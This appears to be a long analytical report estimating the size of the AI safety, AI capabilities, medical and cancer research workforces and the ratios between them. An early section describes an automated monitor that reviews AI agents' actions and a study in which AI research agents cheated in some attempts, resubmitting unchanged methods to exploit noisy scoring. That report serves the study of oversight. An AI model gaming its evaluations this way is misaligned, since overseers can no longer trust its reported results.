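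METR cautioned that the acceleration might not extend to messier tasks. In a reply quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. A doubling is still far less than 126,000 additional researchers might be expected to achieve. This may be partly because researchers run out of ideas or compute before they run out of labour, so the agents may have more than doubled the labour available. But the gap is another reason not to count each agent as one researcher.

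Agents also do safety work that would once have required people, so a staff list doesn't show how much of this work is done. Raj reports that an automated monitor at Anthropic checks every action by these agents before they carry it out, usually within seconds. In August it examined over a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 go to a human. If each case took a reviewer two hours, 2.5 people could do all the human review.

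### An experiment with automated safety researchers

AI agents might do safety research as well as monitoring. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an early trial from April 2026 in which nine agents worked on a problem that two human researchers had worked on for a week. The agents worked for about 800 hours in total and used $18,000 of compute. Because they had about ten times as many hours as the researchers, a better result from the agents in such a trial wouldn't show that an hour of their work is worth an hour of a person's.

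*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a larger experiment. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that would reduce each of ten ways in which models misbehave, including deception, flattery, bias and giving in to jailbreaks. They tried to improve small models, with about 2 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

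Four agents first surveyed the literature, then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five proposed a method, wrote a short paper describing it and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one high-end chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents could read one another's findings before trying again. They could not train on benchmark questions or copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and another AI system checked their code for violations before each run. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

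For each benchmark, they calculated how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score a method had closed:

closed fraction = (new score − original score) ÷ (1 − original score)

If a model's score rose from 0.6 to 0.9, for example, the method closed 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 75% of the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions across three to five benchmarks. A method that closed 80%, 50% and 20% of the gap on three benchmarks would score about 43%. One that closed 80%, 80% and nothing would score zero, because the geometric mean multiplies the fractions together. This prevents an agent from doing well by improving the score on only one benchmark.

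The agents found methods that improved all ten types of behaviour and, according to Anthropic, closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the type. For each type, the best method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Methods chosen partly for their scores on that benchmark then worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also usually did better in longer simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. These conversations are a better test than the benchmark because their results weren't used to choose the methods.

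For comparison, 28 human researchers submitted 30 ideas on seven of the ten problems. They averaged 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the problems. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could use AI to search for papers and write it up, but the idea had to be their own. Chen and colleagues then implemented the ideas and scored them in the same way.

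On all seven problems, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, the agents' methods closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs, compared with an average of 20% for six researchers' proposals.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, mainly because the humans couldn't revise their ideas. An agent that scored zero because one benchmark hadn't improved could see why and fix it, but a researcher who made the same mistake kept the zero. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both kept the model's general abilities intact and scored above zero. The winning method was also the best of about 150 the agents tried, and with that many attempts and noisy scores, some methods will do well partly by luck. A fairer test would give the humans the same feedback and compute, and several days to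 use them. Researchers at frontier laboratories might also have more time and stronger incentives, and some would have better ideas.

A company might still use agents because they cost less. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour, excluding the chips for training, while they paid the humans $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one person to spend eight hours on one idea.

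They also tested whether the agents needed human direction. Thirty runs started from one of the human ideas and another 30 let the agents choose, and the two groups got similar results. Both groups drew on human research, since they began by reading the same published papers and mostly improved methods they found there. For flattery, 98% of the agents' proposals used one published approach. In a single trial, removing the literature survey reduced the score from 29.4% to 20.7%.

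One part of the study was closer to a frontier laboratory's real work. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to create training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The model trained on this data scored 65% on a test covering the ten problems, compared with 72% for the released model. That is impressive, but the released model's training also had to address problems that the test didn't cover.

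Chen and colleagues found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), usually by resubmitting an unchanged method in case it scored higher by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the researchers warned that an agent trying harder to avoid detection might succeed.

The main limitation is that all ten problems already had benchmarks. Much alignment research is about problems that nobody knows how to measure, such as whether an argument for a new model's safety is sound. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that agents could make systematic errors in such work that neither they nor their supervisors notice, leaving a company wrongly confident that its next model is safe. If so, a thousand agents could all make the same error, and their agreement would be much less reassuring than agreement among a thousand independent researchers.

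### How agents could change the balance without anyone moving

A company could divide its agents and compute between safety and capabilities very differently from how it divides its staff. Agents are most useful where a computer can score the result, and Chen and colleagues worry that feedback is easier to get in capabilities research. Capabilities teams also train the largest models, so their researchers may have far more compute per person.

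Suppose a laboratory has 100 safety researchers, who each run five AI agents, and 900 capabilities researchers, who each run fifteen. Suppose also that an agent does 5% as much useful work as a person in safety, where much of the work is hard to check, and 10% as much in capabilities.

| | Safety | Capabilities | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Agents | 500 | 13,500 | 3.6% |
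| Agents' work, in full-time researchers | 25 | 1,350 | 1.8% |
| Total work | 125 | 2,250 | 5.3% |

The agents make both groups more productive, but safety's share of the work falls by almost half. The laboratory could still truthfully say that 10% of its researchers work on safety. It could also reverse the change by reassigning agents, which would be much faster than hiring. If it moved 5,000 agents from capabilities to safety, and they were as useful as the agents already working on safety, safety's share of the total work would rise to about 18%. The percentages for agents' usefulness are invented, and no laboratory has published real ones.

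Shares of compute would need equally careful interpretation. If a laboratory used 6 of its 100 units for safety, then started a training run that needed another 100, safety's share would fall from 6% to 3% with no change in the safety work. The same laboratory could look twice as committed to safety in a week without a large run. A measurement over a whole year, with the largest training runs shown separately, would be much harder to misread.

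To make the comparison properly, outsiders would need four sets of numbers from each company:

- how much time its staff spend on safety, including people outside the safety teams
- how it divides compute over a full year
- how many hours agents work on each purpose, or how many tokens they generate
- how much agents speed up typical tasks in safety and in capabilities, preferably from trials in which teams do similar work with and without them

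A company would also have to publish the rules it used to classify work that makes models both safer and more capable. Otherwise it could raise its reported safety share by relabelling ordinary training as safety work.

Anthropic has published only a small part of this information. Its compute figures cover one week, its count of 30,000 agents isn't broken down by purpose, and it didn't tell the Future of Life Institute how many safety staff it has. But it has called on other laboratories to publish comparable figures, and it plans to give outside evaluators access to internal data similar to what its own employees have. They could then check how the company had classified its work, which would be more useful than another estimate based on LinkedIn data.

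Confidentiality will probably limit what the laboratories can publish. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's review because it considered them commercially sensitive and thought they might help other companies move faster. That concern is reasonable for research methods or total compute, but less so for percentages. For example, a company could report that safety received 8% of its compute, 5% of its agents' hours and 12% of its researchers' time without revealing the totals.

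## How many people do medical research and cancer research

The world has roughly 1 million full-time-equivalent (FTE) medical researchers, and perhaps 150,000 FTE work on cancer. The medical figure comes from official statistics, which have large gaps. The cancer figure is much less certain. Governments classify researchers by scientific field, and cancer isn't one of the fields, so any figure is an estimate based on grants and papers.

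### How governments count medical researchers

Countries that follow the OECD's *Frascati Manual* can report their researchers under six fields: natural sciences, engineering and technology, medical and health sciences, agricultural sciences, social sciences, and humanities and the arts. The figures come from regular national surveys of public and private organisations that do research, according to Our World in Data's *Researchers in R&D per million people* (2025). The United Nations uses researchers per million inhabitants as an indicator for its development goals, and the World Bank's *Goal 9* takes its definitions from the *Frascati Manual*. Figures from different countries should therefore be roughly comparable.

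The World Health Organization (WHO)'s *Health researchers (in full-time equivalent) per million inhabitants, by income group* (2025) gives an average of 400 full-time equivalent medical researchers per million people in high-income countries and 7 per million in low-income ones. Countries range from 0.2 per million in Zimbabwe to 1,243 per million in Singapore. WHO combines national figures from UNESCO, the OECD and two regional bodies. The medical field includes basic medicine, clinical medicine, health sciences and health biotechnology.

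These averages cover only 83 countries, fewer than half of WHO's members. WHO uses each country's latest figure since 2010, so one country's figure can be more than a decade older than another's. UNESCO last updated its part of the data in March 2021. The average for high-income countries rose from 353 to 400 in two years, or about 6% a year. Hiring may explain some of this rise, but the average can also change when a country starts reporting or revises its data.

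*Rising pharmaceutical innovation in the Global South* gives an average of 107 medical researchers per million people in upper-middle-income countries, based on an earlier version of the WHO data. Within this group, Bulgaria had 409 per million, more than the average for rich countries, while Colombia had 14. Egypt had 206, the most of any lower-middle-income country. It is therefore risky to assume that a country with no data resembles others with similar incomes.

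### The American count

The Bureau of Labor Statistics found about 165,300 medical scientist jobs in the United States in 2024 and expected the number to grow by 9% over ten years, to 179,600. Its separate survey of employers found 136,620 for May 2023. Hiring is unlikely to explain most of the 21% difference, which is more than twice the growth the Bureau expected over a decade. Differences in method, such as the survey's omission of the self-employed, probably matter too.

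About 34% of the 165,300 jobs, or 56,000, are at organisations whose main business is scientific research and development. Hospitals have 24% and state universities 11%. Drug manufacturers have only 3%, or about 5,000 jobs. This may be partly because a company's research site can count as a scientific research business. Drug companies also employ many chemists, biochemists and microbiologists, who are counted under other occupations.

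The American count omits some people who do medical research. The Bureau classifies epidemiologists and university teachers under separate occupations, so the count probably misses many medical-school professors who run laboratories. Occupation is also an imperfect guide to who does research, since only a fraction of professionals in science, technology, engineering and mathematics work directly on R&D (OECD, 2026).

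The United States has about 340 million people, so 165,300 jobs is roughly 490 per million. That is close to WHO's average of 400 for high-income countries, which suggests the average is the right order of magnitude. A Frascati count of the United States would add research by professors but count part-time work as less than a full person.

### Who the official figures miss

WHO warns that many countries known to develop and publish health research are missing from its data. Their absence matters far more than that of small countries with few researchers, because an average for rich countries could be quite wrong if one or two of the countries with the largest research systems don't report data by field.

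OECD's *Research and Development Statistics* (2022) groups business R&D staff by industry. A drug manufacturer's researchers would appear under pharmaceuticals even if they write software, while someone who tests drugs at a specialist research firm could be grouped with people who develop batteries. Adding everyone in pharmaceuticals to the count of medical researchers would therefore include some people who do other work and miss some who study medicine. It would also count some people twice in countries that count company staff by field as well.

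Doctors who both treat patients and do research are the hardest to count. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts doctors and dentists as medical scientists if they mainly do research, and as health practitioners if they mainly provide care. A doctor who sees patients four days a week and does research on the fifth is therefore not counted as a medical scientist. The Frascati rules are fairer, because under them the same doctor counts as 0.2 FTE.

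Counting doctors in full-time equivalents (FTE) depends on knowing how much of their time they spend on research. Suppose a country has 10,000 hospital doctors who do some research, and its statisticians assume they spend 20% of their time on it. This adds 2,000 FTE. If the true share is 10%, the country has overstated their contribution by 1,000 FTE, even though it counted the number of doctors correctly.

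### A world range for medicine

Multiplying the average for each income group by its approximate population gives a first estimate for the world.

| Countries | Population | Medical researchers per million people | Medical researchers (FTE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income | 1.4 billion | 400 | 560,000 |
| Upper-middle-income | 2.8 billion | 107 | 300,000 |
| Lower-middle-income | 3.2 billion | 30 (assumed) | 96,000 |
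| Low-income | 0.7 billion | 7 | 5,000 |
| World | 8.1 billion | 119 | 961,000 |

The figure of 30 for lower-middle-income countries is an assumption. It is close to 27, the geometric mean of the averages for the income groups above and below. If the true figure were 10 or 60, the total would change by less than 100,000.

The upper-middle-income group affects the total more. About half the people in this group live in China, so the estimate could be far off if China has many more or fewer medical researchers than 107 per million people. Halving the group's average would remove 150,000 people from the total, and doubling it would add 300,000.

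A low estimate of about 680,000 uses WHO's earlier average of 353 for high-income countries, half of 107 for upper-middle-income countries and 10 for lower-middle-income countries. A high estimate of about 1.36 million keeps 400 for high-income countries but uses double 107 for upper-middle-income countries and 60 for lower-middle-income countries. Adding some company researchers who are missing from the statistics by field would raise the high estimate to around 1.5 million. A reasonable range is therefore 700,000 to 1.5 million FTE, with 1 million as the best single figure.

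Another estimate uses medicine's share of all researchers. WHO's *Health researchers (in full-time equivalent), as a proportion of all researchers* (2022) puts this at 10% to 13% in most income groups and 14% in low-income countries. If we assume the world has 8 to 10 million FTE researchers in all fields, 10% to 13% gives 800,000 to 1.3 million medical researchers. This fits the range above, but it is a weak check because WHO uses the same national surveys for both sets of figures.

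The number of individuals must be higher than the FTE count, since many doctors and professors do research part-time. If medical researchers spend an average of half their working time on research, 1 million FTE means 2 million people. These estimates cover only researchers, so including technicians would raise the number further.

### Cancer has funding data but no category of its own

Official statistics can't show how many of these people study cancer, because the Frascati classification has categories such as basic medicine and clinical medicine but none for particular diseases. A surgeon comparing two operations for bowel cancer would be counted under clinical medicine, while a biologist studying how tumour cells divide might be counted under natural sciences and so left out of the medical total. It would also be unclear how to count a statistician who divides her time between cancer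 and heart disease.

There is much better information about money. *Global funding for cancer research between 2016 and 2020* (McIntosh, Alam and colleagues, 2023), the first of two large analyses in *The Lancet Oncology*, used Dimensions, a database that then held 6 million research grants from 656 funders. It found 66,388 awards for cancer research from governments and charities, worth $24.5 billion. It excluded awards for delivering cancer care, equipment, infrastructure, conferences and veterinary research.

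Du, Brede and colleagues extended the analysis to 2023 in *Public and philanthropic research funding, publications and research networks for cancer* (2025). They found 107,955 awards worth $51.4 billion in 2023 dollars, or about $6.4 billion a year. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) provided 43% of the money. Cancer Research UK, a charity, provided about 5%. It doesn't publish the amounts of individual awards, so Du and colleagues estimated its spending from annual reports.

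Neither analysis covers company spending, and the totals seem too low even for governments and charities. McIntosh and colleagues found $5.4 billion worldwide for 2018, but they also cite a study that put investment by members of the International Cancer Research Partnership, an alliance of funders, at $8.5 billion that year. According to *Trends in International Cancer Research Investment 2006-2018*, the members come from the United States, Canada, Europe, Japan and Australia. A group that excludes China and many smaller funders can't have spent more than the whole world, so the two studies must count different things. Excluding infrastructure and equipment probably explains part of the gap. Timing could explain some of the rest, because McIntosh and colleagues counted each grant's full value in the year it was awarded.

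The trend over time is also unreliable. Du and colleagues report that annual funding fell every year except 2021, when it rose from $3.4 billion to $9.1 billion. The number of awards rose by 45% that year and their average size nearly doubled. But 2021 is also the first year covered by a new search, whose results they added to earlier data for 2016 to 2020. Funding may really have recovered after the first year of the pandemic, but such a large jump in the year the search changed suggests that the new search also found more of the funding.

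Du and colleagues sorted the awards in the new data with a language model and other machine-learning methods. These methods weren't precise enough in every category, so 13 of the researchers examined 37,300 of the 41,567 awards. Automated and human labels agreed 92% of the time on average, so the data is fairly good evidence of what kinds of research receive funding, even if the total is too low.

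Funding is a poor measure of the number of researchers, though. China provided only 2.6% of the funding, but researchers at Chinese institutions contributed to 37% of the resulting publications. The average Chinese award was about $84,000, compared with $995,000 for an American one. Estimating each country's research workforce from its spending would make the American workforce look 22 times as large as the Chinese one, which is hard to reconcile with the two countries' publications.

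### An estimate from cancer's share of funding

The simplest way to estimate the number of cancer researchers is to multiply the number of medical researchers by cancer's share of health research funding. In *The 10 largest public and philanthropic funders of health research*, Viergever and Hendriks (2016) set out to collect each funder's spending across 20 areas of health. Similar up-to-date figures for many more funders would give cancer's share directly.

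Without them, 15% is a reasonable assumption. The National Cancer Institute received about that share of the NIH budget in 2023. Cancer causes one in five deaths worldwide, according to the University of Southampton's *Study reveals global inequalities in cancer research funding* (2025), so it would receive 20% if funders divided their money in proportion to deaths. But much medical research isn't about a particular disease, so the true share could be closer to 10%.

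Taking 15% of 1 million gives 150,000 FTE cancer researchers. The low estimate is 10% of 700,000, or 70,000, and the high estimate is 20% of 1.5 million, or 300,000.

This method assumes that a cancer researcher costs as much as any other medical researcher. If cancer research needs more expensive equipment or larger trials, 15% of the money would pay for less than 15% of the people. The method also misses cancer biologists whom governments classify under natural sciences. Drug companies may devote a larger share of their research to cancer than public funders do, which would make 15% too low for them.

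### An estimate from the authors of cancer papers

Counting authors includes people regardless of their field, employer or funding. Du and colleagues linked 431,733 publications to the awards they found, with a peak of about 73,000 in 2021. These counts leave out papers with no grant, papers funded by companies, and papers from awards made before 2016.

If the total is two to three times as large, researchers publish about 200,000 cancer papers a year. A count from PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical papers, could replace this assumption, but it would have to exclude papers that only mention cancer in passing, such as a general study of hospital records.

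| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer papers per year | 120,000 | 200,000 | 250,000 |
| Authors per paper | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Names on papers, with repeats | 720,000 | 1,400,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Cancer papers per author that year | 2.5 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Distinct authors | 288,000 | 700,000 | 1,250,000 |
| Share of the year spent on cancer research | 15% | 25% | 40% |
| FTE | 43,000 | 175,000 | 500,000 |

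All these inputs are assumptions. But the middle ones imply that each author spends about six and a half weeks on each paper, close to the seven weeks in the estimate for AI safety. Many authors of medical papers will have spent much less time. A hospital doctor might be listed as an author because she enrolled eight patients in a trial, and a pathologist because he examined the samples. A doctoral student on the same paper might have worked on it for two years.

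The high estimate is probably too high. If the world has about 2 million medical researchers, including part-timers, 1.25 million cancer authors would be equal to more than 60% of that number. Some authors are biologists, engineers or clinicians who aren't counted in the medical statistics, but it seems unlikely that so many researchers publish on one group of diseases each year.

As with AI safety, counting distinct names in author records would remove some of the guesswork. But many cancer researchers share a name, especially in China, where a few surnames are very common. Chinese institutions contribute to so many cancer papers that counting people with the same name as one person could make the field look considerably smaller than it is.

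### An estimate from research grants

The third estimate starts with the people grants support. Du and colleagues found about 13,500 awards a year. If each lasts three years, about 40,000 are active at any time. Among the awards they could classify by type of research, the average was about $450,000, or $150,000 a year over three years.

In the United States, this might pay for one researcher and some materials, while elsewhere it could support several researchers. In Japan, where the average award is only about $89,000, universities probably pay many of the researchers' salaries and the grants cover other costs. If each active award supports an average of 1.5 FTE researchers, the 40,000 awards support 60,000 FTE.

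Three more steps are needed to include the whole field:

- Multiply by 1.6 for missing funding, which is the ratio between the partnership's $8.5 billion and the $5.4 billion that McIntosh and colleagues found for 2018. This gives 96,000 FTE.
- Assume that companies employ half as many cancer researchers as governments and charities support, or 48,000 FTE.
- Add the two numbers, which gives 144,000 FTE.

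If each award supported one researcher and companies added a quarter instead of half, the total would be 80,000. If each award supported three researchers and companies doubled the total, it would be 384,000.

The factor of 1.6 could be too low because the partnership doesn't include every funder. McIntosh and colleagues cite research that found 4,693 organisations paying for cancer research, seven times as many as the 656 funders across all subjects in the database they searched. Most of the others are presumably small. The factor could also be too high, since the partnership's larger total may include buildings and equipment. *Mapping the Global Cancer Research Funding Landscape* (Schmutz, Salignat and colleagues, 2019) identified funders from the acknowledgements in cancer papers. This is a promising way to find missing funders because it doesn't depend on them sharing their records, but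 an acknowledgement seldom shows how many people a grant paid for.

Another estimate could start from the membership of a research society such as the American Association for Cancer Research, which could report how many of its members are active researchers. But societies also admit students and clinicians, and one person can join several. An American society's membership would also be a poor guide to the number of researchers in China. Scaling up from it would require knowing what proportion of cancer researchers join, which is no easier to find out than the number of researchers.

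### About 150,000, give or take a factor of two

The geometric mean of the three middle estimates is about 156,000 FTE. Rounding this to 150,000 avoids suggesting more precision than the inputs allow.

| Method | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer's share of funding | 70,000 | 150,000 | 300,000 |
| Authors of cancer papers | 43,000 | 175,000 | 500,000 |
| Research grants | 80,000 | 144,000 | 384,000 |
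| Geometric mean | 62,000 | 156,000 | 386,000 |

The middle estimates agree more closely than their quality justifies. Each includes at least one guess that could easily change it by half, so the agreement is partly luck. The author-based and grant-based estimates also both use data from Du and colleagues, so both could be too low if their search missed much of the research in some country.

The bottom row gives the range if all three methods are wrong in the same direction. If their errors were independent, the range would be narrower, roughly 90,000 to 265,000. The methods share some assumptions, so a range of 75,000 to 300,000, or half to double the best estimate, is reasonable.

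The most important assumption is how much of each person's time counts as cancer research, because it affects all three methods. National surveys rely on estimates of how much research doctors do, the count of authors depends on the share of the year they spend on cancer research, and the grant calculation depends on how many full-time researchers an award supports. If all three overstate people's time by a factor of two, correcting them lowers the combined estimate from 156,000 to 78,000. The number of cancer papers affects only one of the three estimates, so if it is too high by a factor of two and everything else is right, correcting it lowers the combined estimate to about 124,000.

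The definition of cancer research also affects all three. Du and colleagues classified 32% of the funding under a general category that includes laboratory work unrelated to any one type of cancer. A biologist who studies how healthy cells repair their DNA may produce knowledge that is essential for treating cancer, but she might never call herself a cancer researcher. Counting everyone like her could raise the total towards 300,000. Counting only people who work directly on preventing, detecting or treating cancer would give a much lower number.

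### Laboratories, clinics and drug companies

Assuming companies employ half as many researchers as governments and charities support, about 50,000 of the 150,000 FTE work for companies, and public or charitable money supports the other 100,000. This split is little better than a guess. Even good figures on company spending wouldn't be enough to determine it, because drug companies pay hospitals and specialist firms to run many of their trials.

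The evidence for how the other 100,000 are divided is somewhat better. Du and colleagues classified awards by type of research, except for those from Cancer Research UK. The table is based on the assumption that a given amount of money pays for the same number of researchers for each type of research.

| Type of research | Share of classified funding | Researchers (FTE) |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory research before trials in people | 80% | 80,000 |
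| Clinical trials | 8% | 8,000 |
| Public health, including studies of behaviour and whole populations | 8% | 8,000 |
| Work that combines several of these | 4% | 4,000 |

The figure for clinical trials is probably too low. Hospitals pay many of the doctors and nurses who run trials, so their salaries may not appear in research grants. Trials also spend money on treatment, scans and record-keeping, which would make the figure too high, but this effect would have to be large to offset the staff time that grants don't cover. The classification also covers only public and charitable funding, so it leaves out the people whom companies employ or pay to run their many trials of new cancer drugs.

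Oncologists who only treat patients don't belong in any row, because treating patients isn't research unless it is also meant to produce new knowledge. McIntosh and colleagues likewise excluded awards for the delivery of care. Clinical trials make this distinction harder to apply, because an oncologist may give a patient the standard treatment and then spend ten minutes recording the result for a study. Only the extra work for the study should count as research. If that work takes up 5% of her year, she falls below the OECD's minimum of 0.1 FTE and isn't counted in either the headcount or the FTE total.

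A popular claim about the number of cancer researchers could reasonably refer to 100,000 FTE outside companies, 150,000 FTE including companies, or 700,000 people who published on cancer in a year. The last figure is nearly five times the second.

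## The counts compared on the same definitions

A ratio between two fields means little unless both counts use equally broad definitions and the same unit. The table below gives the estimates for AI safety, AI capabilities and medicine. Where only a range was available, the table uses its geometric mean. The narrow safety figures start from the 1,100 people listed in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* and allow for people it missed.

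| Field | Definition | Estimate | Range | Year | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, narrow | Technical and non-technical staff | 1,600 FTE | 1,100–2,200 | 2025 | Organisational count, adjusted for omissions |
| AI safety, narrow | Technical staff only | 730 FTE | 600–900 | 2025 | Organisational count, adjusted for omissions |
| AI safety, broad | Authors of safety papers | 25,000 people | 15,000–37,500 | Average year, 2018–2023 | Publication count and guesses |
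| AI safety, broad | The same authors' time on safety | 5,000 FTE | 1,500–15,000 | Average year, 2018–2023 | Publication count and guesses |
| AI capabilities, narrow | People who train the most capable models | 2,200 people | 1,000–5,000 | 2025 | Career profiles and author lists |
| AI capabilities, narrow | Research and engineering staff at frontier laboratories | 7,700 people | 4,000–15,000 | 2025 | Staff totals and a guessed technical share |
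| AI capabilities, broad | Machine-learning researchers and engineers | 250,000 people | 100,000–600,000 | 2025 | Career profiles and publication data |
| All AI research | People who publish on AI | 800,000 people | 500,000–1.3 million | 2025 | Publication data |
| Cancer research | Researchers | 150,000 FTE | 75,000–300,000 | About 2023 | Funding, authors and grants |
| Cancer research | Authors of cancer papers | 700,000 people | 290,000–1.25 million | About 2023 | Publication count and guesses |
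| Medical research | Researchers | 1 million FTE | 700,000–1.5 million | Latest national figures since 2010 | Official statistics |

Qureshi's estimate of a few thousand people for February 2026 is above the range for narrow AI safety, perhaps partly because her definition is broader.

### One country with 519,000 or 28 million AI workers

The choice of definition can change a count of AI workers many times over. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (Rathinam and Kinoshita, 2026) estimated that the United States had about 519,000 AI development workers in March 2026, counting people who help to design, train, adapt or deploy AI systems. An older definition from Rathinam and Kinoshita's employer, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gave nearly 28 million, or 54 times as many. It counted everyone in certain occupations, including many people who only use AI tools.

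Rathinam and Kinoshita got the lower number by training a classifier to recognise AI development jobs in advertisements. They multiplied the share of such advertisements in each occupation by the number of people employed in it. The classifier labelled about 94% of advertisements for machine-learning engineers as AI development jobs, but only 52% of those for data scientists. The method assumes that advertised jobs resemble the jobs people already have, which nobody has tested directly for AI roles. Growing teams advertise more, so the estimate could be too high.

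The classifier's accuracy is also uncertain. The published scores imply that it wrongly accepted 7 of the 63 test advertisements that weren't for AI development. At that rate it would have accepted over 50 million of the 485 million advertisements since 2010, but it accepted only 1.6 million. As with ETO's classifier, the test examples must have been unusually hard, so they don't show how well it works on ordinary ones.

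The United States has roughly 21% to 30% of the world's AI authors. If it has the same share of AI development workers, the world has 1.7 to 2.5 million of them, far more than the 100,000 to 600,000 machine-learning researchers and engineers in the table. Much of the difference arises because the American count uses a broader definition. Its most common occupations are data scientists and data engineers, it includes many managers, and a project manager with no technical AI skills can qualify. But the count is still a reason to suspect that the upper limit of 600,000 is too low.

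### How 100,000 and 300 became 300 to 1

The best-known ratio of capabilities researchers to safety researchers is about 300 to 1. In *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment*, Aschenbrenner got it by dividing 100,000 capabilities researchers by 300 safety researchers, which gives 333. Todd's Twitter thread from the year before used the same capabilities figure but only 100 safety researchers, which implies 1,000 to 1.

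The 300 were full-time technical researchers in the narrow sense of AI safety, while the 100,000 could include almost anyone who did machine learning research, such as someone who used it to forecast crop yields. The narrow definition of safety excludes people who test hiring software for discrimination, although that is safety research in the broad sense.

For the same period, Aschenbrenner put the total staff of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic at about 1,500 and the number of safety researchers at 300. If 40% to 60% of the staff were researchers and engineers, there were 600 to 900 of them, or two to three for each safety researcher. The true ratio must have been higher, because this count leaves out Google Brain, Meta and the Chinese developers. But a ratio of 300 to 1 would have required about 90,000 researchers and engineers at frontier laboratories.

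He also compared the roughly seven people on OpenAI's scalable alignment team, which worked on AI systems too capable for people to supervise, with the company's total staff of about 400. That is about 56 other employees for each member of the team. He pointed out that not all of the staff were researchers. If half were, there were about 28 other researchers for each team member. This ratio would still count any researchers who did other kinds of safety work as non-safety researchers.

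The old ratio of 333 to 1 can also mislead when someone updates only the safety count. Dividing 100,000 capabilities researchers by the 1,100 people counted in AI safety in 2025 gives 91 to 1, which looks like a great improvement. Most of the apparent improvement would come from keeping the number of capabilities researchers at 100,000, a figure that nobody had measured.

### What the matched pairs give

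| Pair | Figures | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier laboratory research and engineering staff to technical safety staff (narrow) | 7,700 and 730 | 11 to 1 |
| People who train the most capable models to technical safety staff (narrow) | 2,200 and 730 | 3 to 1 |
| Other AI papers to safety papers (broad), 2019–2024 | 97.2% and 2.8% | 35 to 1 |
| Other papers to safety papers at two leading conferences (ICLR and ICML), 2026 | 91.7% and 8.3% | 11 to 1 |
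| Cancer researchers to AI safety researchers (broad), in FTE | 150,000 and 5,000 | 30 to 1 |
| Cancer authors to AI safety authors (broad) | 700,000 and 25,000 | 28 to 1 |

All of these ratios are far below 300 to 1, but the comparison with frontier laboratories makes the gap look smaller than it is. That comparison includes safety researchers at universities, charities and government institutes, but capabilities researchers only at the laboratories. It leaves out, for example, a professor who invents a better training method.

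The gap is wider inside the laboratories. McAleese lists 85 technical safety staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and none at xAI. The four companies together had perhaps 3,600 to 10,800 researchers and engineers, or 40 to 130 for each person on the list. But his count was probably too low. If the companies had 300 safety staff, in line with Olson's guess of a planeload, the ratio would be between 11 and 35 to 1.

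For the broad definition, counts of papers are better evidence than counts of people, because ETO's safety articles and AI articles come from the same database and many of the gaps in coverage affect both. Dividing 800,000 AI authors by 25,000 safety authors gives a similar ratio, 32 to 1, but the AI figure is for 2025 and the safety figure is an average for 2018 to 2023. Neither comparison isolates capabilities research, because most AI papers that aren't about safety apply existing methods to subjects such as medicine.

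The conference figures from *How much of ML research is about AI safety* are closer to a comparison between people who develop AI methods and people who work on making them safe. But the 91.7% includes papers on fairness and explainability, which ETO would often count as safety.

The two comparisons with cancer research give almost the same ratio partly because they share assumptions about how many papers people write and how much time they spend on each. Both also use an average for AI safety over six years in which the field grew quickly. The AI safety estimate for 2023 alone was about 9,000 FTE, which would reduce the ratio to 17 to 1.

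Cancer research has about 100 times as many people as AI safety in the narrow sense. That ratio is useful for seeing how many people are trying to prevent catastrophes from AI, but the cancer count uses a broader definition. It includes a lot of general biology and research that could prevent only a few deaths, so a matching definition of AI safety would also include work on ordinary failures.

### How uncertainty grows in a ratio

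A ratio is usually more uncertain than either of the numbers in it. Suppose, for example, that the 90% interval is 600 to 4,000 people for AI safety and 10,000 to 200,000 for capabilities. These are round numbers chosen to cover several definitions, so a ratio calculated from them shouldn't be quoted as a measurement.

Suppose also that both estimates are lognormal, as Hilton assumed for his. The median of each is then the geometric mean of the two ends of its interval, and dividing one median by the other gives the median ratio:

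√(10,000 × 200,000) ÷ √(600 × 4,000) = 44,700 ÷ 1,550 ≈ 29

Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction, which makes it possible to combine the errors. The logarithmic width of an interval is the natural logarithm of its upper end divided by its lower end:

- for safety, ln(4,000 ÷ 600) = 1.90
- for capabilities, ln(200,000 ÷ 10,000) = 3.00

If the errors are independent, the ratio's width is √(1.90² + 3.00²) = 3.55. Half of that, about 1.77, is on each side of the median. Since e^1.77 is about 5.9, the interval runs from 29 ÷ 5.9 to 29 × 5.9, or about 5 to 170.

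Dividing the extremes by each other gives too wide a range for the ratio. The lowest capabilities figure divided by the highest safety figure is 2.5, and the highest capabilities figure divided by the lowest safety figure is 333. Either result would be right only if both estimates were badly wrong, in opposite directions. On the assumptions above, the chance that the ratio is over 300 is only about 1.5%.

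The calculation also shows that the capabilities count most needs improving, because it contributes most of the uncertainty in this example. If we knew the exact number of safety staff, and it was the median, the interval would narrow only from 5–170 to about 6–129. An exact number for capabilities would narrow it to 11–75. People have put much more effort into counting safety researchers because they are easier to list.

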